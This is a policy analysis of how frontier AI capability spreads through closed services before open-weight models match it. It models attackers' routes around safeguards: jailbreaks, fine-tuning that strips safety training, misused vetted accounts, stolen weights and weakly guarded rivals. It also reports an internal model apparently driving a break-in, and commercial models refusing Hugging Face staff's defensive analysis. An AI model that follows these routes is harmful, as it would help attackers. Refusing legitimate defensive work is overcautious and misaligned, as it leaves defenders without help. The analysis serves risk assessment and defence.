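# How frontier AI capability spreads through closed services before open weights arrive

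## Closed services, open weights and the wait between them

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. The companies that build them mostly sell them as online services. Customers send requests and receive answers, while the model stays on computers controlled by the company or its partners. Some months later, other developers publish models of about the same ability that anyone can download.

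The months between a capability's release in a closed service and its arrival in open weights can give defenders time to prepare. Software firms can fix the flaws that a stronger model would find, and governments can tighten the rules on ordering synthetic DNA, before criminals get their own copy. But criminals can also open accounts with the closed service, so the protection from this delay depends partly on how well sellers keep dangerous help from customers who want it.

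### Weights and who holds them

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, the network processes a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The strengths of those connections are the model's weights, which are numbers stored in files. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion such parameters, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic analysis of when developers should release weights. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the files costs almost nothing. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run and alter the model without asking the developer.

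The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code to themselves. Closed models differ in how much access outsiders get. Bengio and colleagues give several examples: Google let no outsider use its Flamingo model, users can reach the image generator Midjourney v7 only through a particular application, and the developers of Claude 4 and GPT-5 let other people's software send requests to the model. A model can also start closed and become open-weight later, as Kimi K3 did when Moonshot released it as a hosted service on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later.

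### How a closed model reaches its users

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, shows how companies usually sell access to closed models. Individuals and companies on paid plans can use the model in a chat product. Programmers can use an API, which lets their software send requests to the model on the provider's computers. They pay $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $40 per million received. Businesses that already rent computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can get the model through those companies.

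The developer's rules still apply, at least on paper, to customers who buy from a reseller. When Amazon's cloud business began offering the previous version, it told customers that Anthropic had put the model in a category with extra policies on data retention, safety review and access, and that those policies apply wherever the model is offered (AWS, 2026).

A customer of a closed service can use the model to write code, operate a computer or work through a scientific problem, and can build a product on top of it. But the customer cannot look inside the model, retrain it freely or run it where the provider can't see how it is used. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that a developer that keeps the weights can update its safety filters, cut off a user, watch for patterns of misuse or shut down the whole service. For example,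 the page on which Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 also carries a notice suspending access to the model and another announcing its return.

A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. Download sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove the model, which will deter casual users, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone else has saved. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it.

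An open-weight model can be harder to use than a closed service. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) for Kimi K3, so somebody without a data centre must rent hardware or find a company that hosts the model. A customer of a closed service needs only an account and some money. The closed service may well be more practical for a poorly equipped attacker, provided it doesn't refuse the attacker's requests.

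### Safeguards, jailbreaks and fine-tuning services

Safeguards are the measures a provider uses to stop harmful use. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and many add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Providers also set usage policies, and their staff close the accounts of people who break them. When AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5, it described a second product, Claude Mythos 5, as the same model without the safety classifiers, for a small group of customers.

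A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Sometimes rewording a request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps is enough. The worst case for a provider is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in an area, because once one skilled person finds it, many unskilled people can copy it.

A fine-tuning service trains a closed model further on a customer's data without handing over the weights. Businesses want this to adapt a model to their work, but further training can also weaken its training to refuse harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who used fine-tuning to strip the protections from a closed model. The paper adds that removing protections is far cheaper, and impossible to reverse, when the weights are public.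 Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

### Societal adaptation, and why a wait should help

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the idea that society can use the wait. It divides the path from an AI system to a bad outcome into five stages: somebody develops a capability, it diffuses to various users, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has some wider impact. Most AI safety policy works on the first two stages, development and diffusion. Societal adaptation takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them, and tries to reduce the damage at the later stages. Bernardi and colleagues compare it to adapting to a warmer climate, as opposed to cutting emissions.

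Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal uses a model to write personalised emails that trick a company's staff into giving up access to its systems. The company can respond at several points:

- **Avoid** the harmful use, by making the names and contact details of staff harder for outsiders to find.
- **Defend** against it when it comes, by training staff to recognise a suspicious email.
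- **Remedy** the damage after a successful theft, by having kept false and misleading documents on the servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot trust them.

The main reason to think a wait is valuable is that responding to a threat takes time. Somebody has to spot the threat, work out a response, persuade others to pay for it and check whether it worked. The paper notes that society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. It recommends staged release, in which a company makes a model available to gradually larger groups, expressly to give society more time. If the best models stay ahead of the widely available ones, defenders can also use them to find and repair software flaws before attackers find the same flaws with weaker models.

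Nobody in this literature expects the wait to last, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the price of reaching any fixed level of performance keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The biggest spenders reach each new capability first, and smaller developers reach it later. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that how well society can limit the harm depends on the time between a large developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar point about controls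 on AI chips, which may affect when a capability spreads rather than whether it does.

I find two weak points in this picture.

The wait is useful only if people use it to prepare well, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective most such preparations are against AI. The more serious weakness is that people can use a model through closed services during the wait. The basic calculation in Pilz and colleagues assumes that people can use only the models they can train themselves. They relax this assumption later in the paper, where they explain that an API gives people with little computing power capabilities they could not otherwise reach, while the developer keeps control through safeguards and fees.

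Bernardi and colleagues treat selling a model only through an API, and cutting off customers who break the terms, as ways of limiting diffusion. In their scheme, safeguards on a closed service therefore help determine how much diffusion society must adapt to, rather than being part of the adaptation. If users can get around those safeguards, the capability has already spread further than the release dates of open-weight models would suggest.

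### The claim as three premises and a conclusion

Two lengths of time need separate names. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some capability and an open-weight model matching it; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at only several months. The protective lag is the time between a dangerous capability first existing and a given kind of attacker being able to use it by any route. It is tempting to measure the open-weight lag and assume that the protective lag is the same. The argument against doing so runs as follows:

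1. Frontier capability is on sale at launch.
2. What separates a buyer from dangerous use is then the provider's safeguards and policy.
3. Safeguards and policy fail sooner than open weights arrive, at least for some models and some attackers.
4. So safeguards, as well as the secrecy of the weights, set the protective lag.

Launch records can largely settle whether frontier capability is on sale from the start. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, initially to a limited set of organisations, with access for paying ChatGPT users and API customers rolling out, according to InfoQ (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, published the week after the model's introduction, lists it as available in the API. That delay of days is minor compared with an open-weight lag of months. Models that never go on sale are better evidence against the premise that frontier capability is sold from the start.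 Commey describes an internal-only OpenAI research model, running with reduced safeguards, that mainly drove a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. If developers routinely hold back their most dangerous capabilities, or give them only to vetted customers, then the public launch is the wrong place to start looking for buyers.

Safeguards and policy are the barriers that a provider controls once its model is on sale, but they are not the only ones a buyer faces. A hacker still has to choose a target, get in and stay hidden. Somebody who wants a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory skill, though Bengio and colleagues say that it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold such people back. The best evidence that safeguards stand in a buyer's way would be a trial in which people attempt a harmful task with the same model, with and without its safeguards, and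 do much better without them. If people using the model without safeguards did no better than people using a search engine and older tools, the model would offer no uplift (extra help in doing harm beyond what is already available), and it would matter little whether its safeguards held.

Most of the argument depends on the timing in premise 3. Testing that premise requires knowing when a particular kind of attacker could first get usable help from the closed service, and when an open-weight model could first give the same help. A jailbreak that ordinary criminals could find or buy within weeks of launch, and that didn't degrade the answers, would be strong evidence for the premise. So would records of real attacks carried out through closed services. It would be evidence against the premise if safeguards withstood determined attack until an equally capable open-weight model appeared, or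 if a provider reliably caught intruders before they finished their work. A jailbreak by professional testers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small-time fraudster might not be able to do the same.

There is some reason to think that safeguards are not flimsy. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work on their own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. However, one cannot infer much from these refusals about how well safeguards would stop an attacker who sets out to trick the model.

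If the three premises hold, some version of the conclusion follows, but its practical importance varies from one attacker to another. A state agency that steals the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, so its lag depends on the security of the developer's computers. An amateur with no other route depends on what the service will answer. Access through a leaky service is also less useful than a copy of the weights, since the provider can fix the leak or close the account. According to Commey, the time sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute, through any channel, has not been measured. What counts as adequate also depends on the task, since a model may be good enough to find a flaw in a program but not to carry out the break-in alone. A protective lag measured for one kind of attacker and one capability may therefore be badly wrong for another.

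## How fast and how widely a new frontier model reaches users

Developers and paying subscribers now usually get a new frontier model within days of its announcement, and a few chosen companies get it before the announcement. People on free plans often wait weeks and then get a smaller model from the same family. An attacker needs to belong to only one of these groups, so the average wait matters less than the wait for the group that is easiest to join.

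### GPT-6 Astra, from announcement to free accounts

The organisations that got GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the day it was announced, belonged to a program called Daybreak Access, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Cognition added Astra to its coding agent, Devin, on launch day, so some programmers could presumably use the model through Devin before they could buy it from OpenAI.

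OpenAI promised access "over the coming days" to everyone on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, to API customers, and to businesses that rent computing from Microsoft or Amazon. It seems to have kept that promise, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list Astra as an option in ChatGPT's voice feature on September 9, six days after the announcement. OpenAI phased the model in account by account, so two people on the same plan could get it on different days, according to Founderz's *ChatGPT-6 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Staff at large companies could have a longer wait, because Astra was off on Enterprise plans until an administrator enabled it.

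Free users waited five weeks for GPT-6, and they did not get Astra. OpenAI brought GPT-6 to the ordinary chat window for paying customers on October 7 and began extending it to the Free and Go plans the next day. In the chat window, most paying customers got a version called Sol, and free users got one called Luna. Astra stayed in the Pro reasoning option and in the products for longer work.

Something similar happened with the previous generation. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, 2026. On August 6 it made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users and gave them unlimited text chats, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). But Luna was the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI itself said Luna did not advance the frontier. So even when a new generation reaches all ChatGPT users,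 most of them may not get the capability that worried people at the launch.

OpenAI kept adding ways to use the new models after the first week. On September 29 it introduced dots, agents that run on Astra and keep working between conversations. That day it also began letting some subscribers spend their ChatGPT allowance inside other companies' software, without getting an API key. 赛博禅心 (2026) counts 16 partners in that scheme in *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's annual launch event.

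### Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini

Anthropic gave customers access to Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the day it announced the model. Developers could use it through the API, and companies on usage-billed plans had full access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered it on their clouds, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

Subscribers on the monthly Pro, Max and Team plans also got Fable 5 on the first day, but Anthropic intended to include it in their plans only until June 22. After that, they would have to buy usage credits to use it until Anthropic had enough computing capacity to include it again. But Anthropic suspended the model for everyone on June 12, after a government order, and it returned on July 1.

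Selected companies had been using a model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, since April, two months before the public launch. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so the period of restricted access was about half as long as that lag. During those two months, an ordinary criminal could not buy the capability from Anthropic. The premise that frontier capability is on sale at launch is therefore accurate only for the public launch.

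The product that went on sale in June was also less capable in some areas than the underlying model. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most customers would rarely notice, although these sessions matter most for misuse.

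Google can reach more people on the first day because it can put a model into products they already use. When it released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, everyone could use the flagship version, Gemini 3 Pro, in the Gemini app that day. Roth reports in The Verge that Google had never done this with a flagship before. Developers got it in Google's programming tools. Google also put Gemini 3 into its search engine that day, which the company's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* says it had never done with a new Gemini model.

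Gemini 3 launched in Google Search through AI Mode, a part of Search that works like a chatbot, and at first only paying subscribers in the United States could select it, according to TechInformed. *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* (Goldman, 2025) gives two billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above search results. AI Overviews is a different feature, so that figure is not a count of launch-day Gemini 3 users.

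A later release, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did go that wide. Google made it the default model in AI Mode worldwide on the day it announced the change at its 2026 developer conference. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) puts AI Mode at more than a billion monthly users. None of them had to sign up or choose anything. However, Flash is Google's line of faster and cheaper models, and with Gemini 4 the company again reserved its larger models for people who pay. By early December 2026 everyone could use the Hydrogen version in the Gemini app and Search. The Neon and Carbon versions were for paying tiers, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

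### How many people that is

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that it passed a million users in five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Those people were trying a new kind of product, whereas a model released in 2026 goes to an audience that already has accounts, apps and saved payment details.

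OpenAI announces its usage figures irregularly. Willison (2024) recorded one count, and Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, recorded later figures that Altman read out on stage. OpenAI published another set early in 2026. Adam Fry, who runs the company's consumer products, gave the latest count at an event in New York on November 2, 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

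| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users | Tokens per minute through OpenAI's API | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million | 200 million | Willison |
| August 2024 | 200 million | | Willison |
| October 2025 | over 800 million | 6 billion | Willison |
| Early 2026 | over 900 million | over 15 billion | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion | | IT之家 |

Between 2023 and early 2026, the number of weekly users grew about ninefold, while API volume grew about 75-fold to more than 21 trillion tokens a day. Since the number of users grew so much less, a lot of the growth in API volume must come from longer jobs and from software that sends requests on its own.

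The user counts need some caution because people with several accounts or devices can appear more than once, as OpenAI acknowledges in a study cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

The number of subscribers is a better guide to the spread of frontier capability than the total number of users. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI had just over 50 million subscribers, or about one user in eighteen. If the strongest model goes only to paying customers, a launch still reaches tens of millions of people through the chat product, in addition to business customers. OpenAI claimed more than two million businesses in July 2026, according to CTV News. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows 11,900 customers above $100,000.

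A new product spreads more slowly because people have to decide to try it. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in early September 2026. By October 21, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

### Price, computing capacity and borders

Fable 5 and Astra both launched at $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received. At those prices, having a model read two million tokens of program code and write 200,000 tokens in reply costs $30. The same job would have cost $75 on Claude Mythos Preview, which was priced at $25 and $125 according to Quartz (2026). A professional criminal could easily afford $30, but running the job against 10,000 targets would cost $300,000.

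Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work estimating that token prices fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study of two mathematics tests, in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one and threefold on the other.

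These figures are for abilities that earlier models already had, and the newest model can remain expensive while they fall. But the expensive period may be brief. On September 29, less than four weeks after Astra's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which 赛博禅心 describes as close to Astra in intelligence at a fifth of the price. Cost per task can also fall when a newer model needs fewer tokens or attempts. According to Anthropic's filing, customers' cost per task was 40% lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. Price probably delays a poor or high-volume user by weeks or months but barely delays someone with a single valuable target.

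A shortage of computing capacity is harder for providers to fix. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. They conclude that a shortage is close or has already begun. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply that November. Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) points out that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to the three cloud companies that resell its models.

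Providers ration access through usage caps and more expensive plans. In September, OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan with the highest usage allowance of its Pro plans and a faster version of Astra. Usage caps restrict people who run agents all day much more than people who need a few good answers. An attacker who needs one long session may stay within an ordinary allowance, but one who needs thousands of sessions has to pay API rates or use many accounts.

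Access also depends on where a user lives. OpenAI launched dots for Pro users, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of supported countries, and China and Russia have long been missing from both. Payment can be an obstacle too. Until October 21, 2026, people in Vietnam could not pay for ChatGPT with MoMo, a local payment app. These restrictions keep out many casual users, but they are much less effective against someone with a foreign payment card and a way to hide their location.

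### Access, use and effective use

Somebody has access to a model if they can send it requests, and they use it if they do. They use it effectively if the answers let them do something they otherwise could not have done, or could not have done as well or as cheaply. The figures above mostly measure access and use, but harm depends on effective use, which is much harder to count.

Much use appears to be light. Users of Anthropic's Enterprise plan who do not write code spend on average less than $75 a month, which is less than the price of two and a half of the $30 jobs described above. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, about two million people a week used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where the models do much of their longest work.

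At the other extreme is Stripe, a payments company that tested Fable 5 before its launch. Stripe reported that the model converted a 50-million-line program in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Stripe has engineers who can describe such a job precisely and test the result. A customer without that expertise pays the same price for the same model but may get much less out of it.

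The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how well models can complete whole jobs by testing them on projects like those that companies give to remote freelancers. Fable 5 completed 16.1% of them to a professional standard, about double the score of the next-best model, according to the Center for AI Safety. In October 2025 the best score was 2.5%. In mid-2026, a customer who could not check or repair the work would still have been disappointed most of the time. But the share of projects that needed no repair had grown more than sixfold in about eight months, and as that share grows, people need less skill to use models effectively.

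### Slow organisations and lone attackers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve. They distinguish between the invention of new methods, the building of products, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work.

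Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else alone. The large gains came after they redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work, which took about forty years. Safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

A billion people can try a product long before their employers reorganize work around it, so large user numbers are compatible with slow adoption at work. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

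Most of these obstacles don't apply to a lone attacker, who has no colleagues to retrain, no purchasing department and no regulator to satisfy. Attackers can also tolerate more errors. A fraudster who sends a thousand messages can ignore the hundred that came out badly, while a hospital cannot rely on a system that is wrong one time in ten. A lone attacker could therefore start using a new model for crime in the week it reaches their account, if the model doesn't refuse their requests.

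Attackers still have to learn what the model is good at, and a beginner may not be able to tell whether a failed piece of attack code is nearly right or worthless. Many of the most damaging criminals work in groups, such as ransomware gangs and large scam operations. These groups have staff, suppliers and settled routines, so some of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to them, though they have fewer rules to follow than a bank.

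The argument applies fully to most defenders. On OpenAI's Enterprise plans, an administrator had to switch Astra on before a customer's security staff could use it, while anyone with a personal Plus subscription needed no such permission. If organisations adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a public launch may give individual attackers a head start over the hospitals and water companies they attack.

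Programs such as Daybreak Access reduce this head start by giving some defenders the model first. They help most when the chosen companies make software that everyone else runs, though other organisations still have to install the fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defence against misuse outside the model, for example in filters that catch phishing emails. A mail provider can update such a filter for all its customers at once, without waiting for each of them to reorganise.

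## The protective lag as the shortest of several routes

An attacker needs only one way to get a capability, and will normally take the quickest. Slower ways add nothing to the protective lag. For an attacker *a* who wants to do a harm *h*, the lag in days is

*L*(*a*, *h*) = the smallest value, over all routes *r*, of *d*(*r*, *h*) + *u*(*a*, *r*, *h*)

*d* is the day route *r* first provides access to a model good enough for *h*, and *u* is how many more days *a* needs to turn that access into a working attack. Day 0 is the day the capability first exists, usually before the developer announces it. Only routes within *a*'s budget count.

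The preparation time *u* covers renting hardware, learning what the model does well and testing the result. That might take a security professional an afternoon and an amateur several months.

Attackers have six main routes to a frontier capability:

- They can open an account with the leading developer and find a jailbreak. In that case *d* is the launch date plus the time the safeguards hold.
- They can use a rival service of similar ability with weaker safeguards.
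- They can pay a fine-tuning service to train the model further, so that it refuses less.
- They can misuse an account that has more freedom than their own, such as the stolen login of a vetted security firm.
- They can steal the weights.
- They can wait for an open-weight model of the same ability.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a developer launches a model on the day its new capability first exists, and attackers need no time to learn to use it. The developer's safeguards hold for 30 days. A rival with weak safeguards sells an equally capable model from day 90, and an open-weight model with the same capability arrives on day 180. The protective lag is 30 days, while an estimate based only on open weights would be six months.

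If the leading developer's safeguards held indefinitely, the lag would be 90 days, because attackers would turn to the rival. Further improvements to the leader's safeguards would not lengthen it. If the rival improved its safeguards enough to hold until day 150, the lag would rise to 150 days, but it could not exceed 180 days unless open weights came later. The leader has little control over the rival's safeguards or when open weights arrive. The rival may be in another country, and it may even win customers by refusing fewer requests.

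A developer can also delay the public launch. If it sold only to vetted customers for the first 60 days, and its safeguards then held for 30 days as before, the lag would be 90 days.

Real attackers need time and money, and they have different amounts of both. The table gives invented numbers for two of them, a novice and a well-funded group. The novice has a few hundred dollars and no security training, and no jailbreak is circulating that a novice could copy. The well-funded group has skilled staff and several million dollars. Each sum is the day the route opens plus the days of preparation.

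| Route | Novice | Well-funded group |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded frontier service | cannot get past the safeguards | 20 + 5 = 25 |
| Weakly guarded rival | 90 + 60 = 150 | 90 + 5 = 95 |
| Fine-tuned version | lacks the skill | 35 + 10 = 45 |
| Misused account | over budget | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Stolen weights | over budget | 60 + 30 = 90 |
| Open weights | 180 + 80 = 260 | 180 + 10 = 190 |
| **Protective lag** | **150** | **15** |

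The leader's safeguards delay the novice by 90 days. Without them, the novice could start on day 0 and finish preparing on day 60, rather than day 150. The safeguards delay the well-funded group by only ten days, from day 5 to day 15, because the group gets in through an account that they don't cover. If the leader made such accounts impossible to misuse, the group would find a jailbreak instead and lose only another ten days. To hold the group off until day 90, the leader would have to close the account, jailbreak and fine-tuning routes together.

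These examples use fixed dates, but nobody knows in advance when a jailbreak will appear or a rival will catch up. Commey therefore gives each route a constant chance of opening per unit of time, independent of the others, so the rates add up. If the three routes in the first example open after 30, 90 and 180 days on average, the combined rate is 1/30 + 1/90 + 1/180 = 1/20 per day, and the average wait is 20 days. This is shorter than the average for any single route because any of the three may open early. If the leader's safeguards never fail, the average wait is 60 days, compared with 90 when the dates are fixed.

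The assumption that the routes are independent is doubtful, because a jailbreak that works on one service may also work on another. Routes would then open together, and the average wait would move back up towards 30 days.

Chinese developers provided something close to the weakly guarded rival in 2026. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the government testers' results on Kimi K3 point the same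 way.

However, neither company kept its weights secret for long. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after eleven days. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold the weights back for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When the weakly guarded rival is also an open-weight developer, attackers can use its service only a few days before the weights are released. A gap like the one between day 90 and day 180 occurs only if the rival keeps its weights secure but guards its service poorly.

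### How far open weights trail

Once an open-weight model matches a capability, safeguards on closed services can no longer keep that capability from anyone who can afford to run the model. For attackers who can, the protective lag is therefore at most the open-weight lag plus their preparation time.

Several organisations have measured the open-weight lag. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and then an earlier Z.ai model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research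 that rates models by how long their hacking tasks would take a person. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) is the newest comparison.

| Date | Ability and models | Open-weight lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General, average since January 2023 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Spring 2026 | Hacking, by length of task | 5.7 months | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | General, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
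| May 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| December 2026 | General, Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |

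Some of the spread comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months instead of four. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, but the margins of error overlap so much that the two could be equal.

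The choice of tests matters at least as much. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI put it eight months behind, using benchmarks it had chosen in advance, including some that are not public. Results on individual tests show why the two estimates differ. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known public set of science questions, against 91% for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs into another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus scored 60%.

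Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. An attack on a real company is more like a private test, since nobody has trained the model on that company's network. Public benchmarks are therefore likely to understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

CAISI combines its results using a method that psychologists use for exams. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the comparison, scored 1260. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about fourteen times as high as V4 Pro's. An eight-month lag can therefore mean a large difference in what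 a user gets.

The lag also varies by ability. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four in hacking. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Even within hacking, AISI measured different lags on different tests. On 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran it on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, but the simulations are closer to what an attacker wants to do.

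AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have narrowed the gap in hacking by mid-2026. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months does not show that the gap widened again, because Epoch used different tests.

All of these numbers describe capabilities that open-weight models have already matched, so they are less informative about how long the newest capabilities will take. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability when it appeared, according to Epoch AI, and AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat such a jump. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could, like Mythos Preview, build complete attacks on software by itself. That was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Passing that threshold does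 not make the two models equally good, but an attacker may care more about the threshold than about an average score.

The leading closed models in these tests also differ from the ones customers can buy, because CAISI tested them with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. In its ordinary form, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks. An attacker whom the closed services reliably turn away may therefore get more help from a weaker open-weight model as soon as it appears.

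### Delaying attackers and delaying defenders

Commey asks who is delayed when a developer withholds a model, and separates three lengths of time that are easy to confuse. The first is the lag between release dates, shown in the table above. The second is the time a particular group needs to get an adequate substitute by any channel, including theft, copying and resold access. The third is the time until somebody puts a working attack or defence into use.

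The model has sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and scattered defenders, such as hospitals and volunteers who maintain software. In its baseline, the attackers take 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and the defenders take 1.43 years. Commey chose these values for illustration. Under them, secrecy delays the defenders more than the sophisticated attackers, because a hospital won't steal weights or buy access from a criminal reseller.

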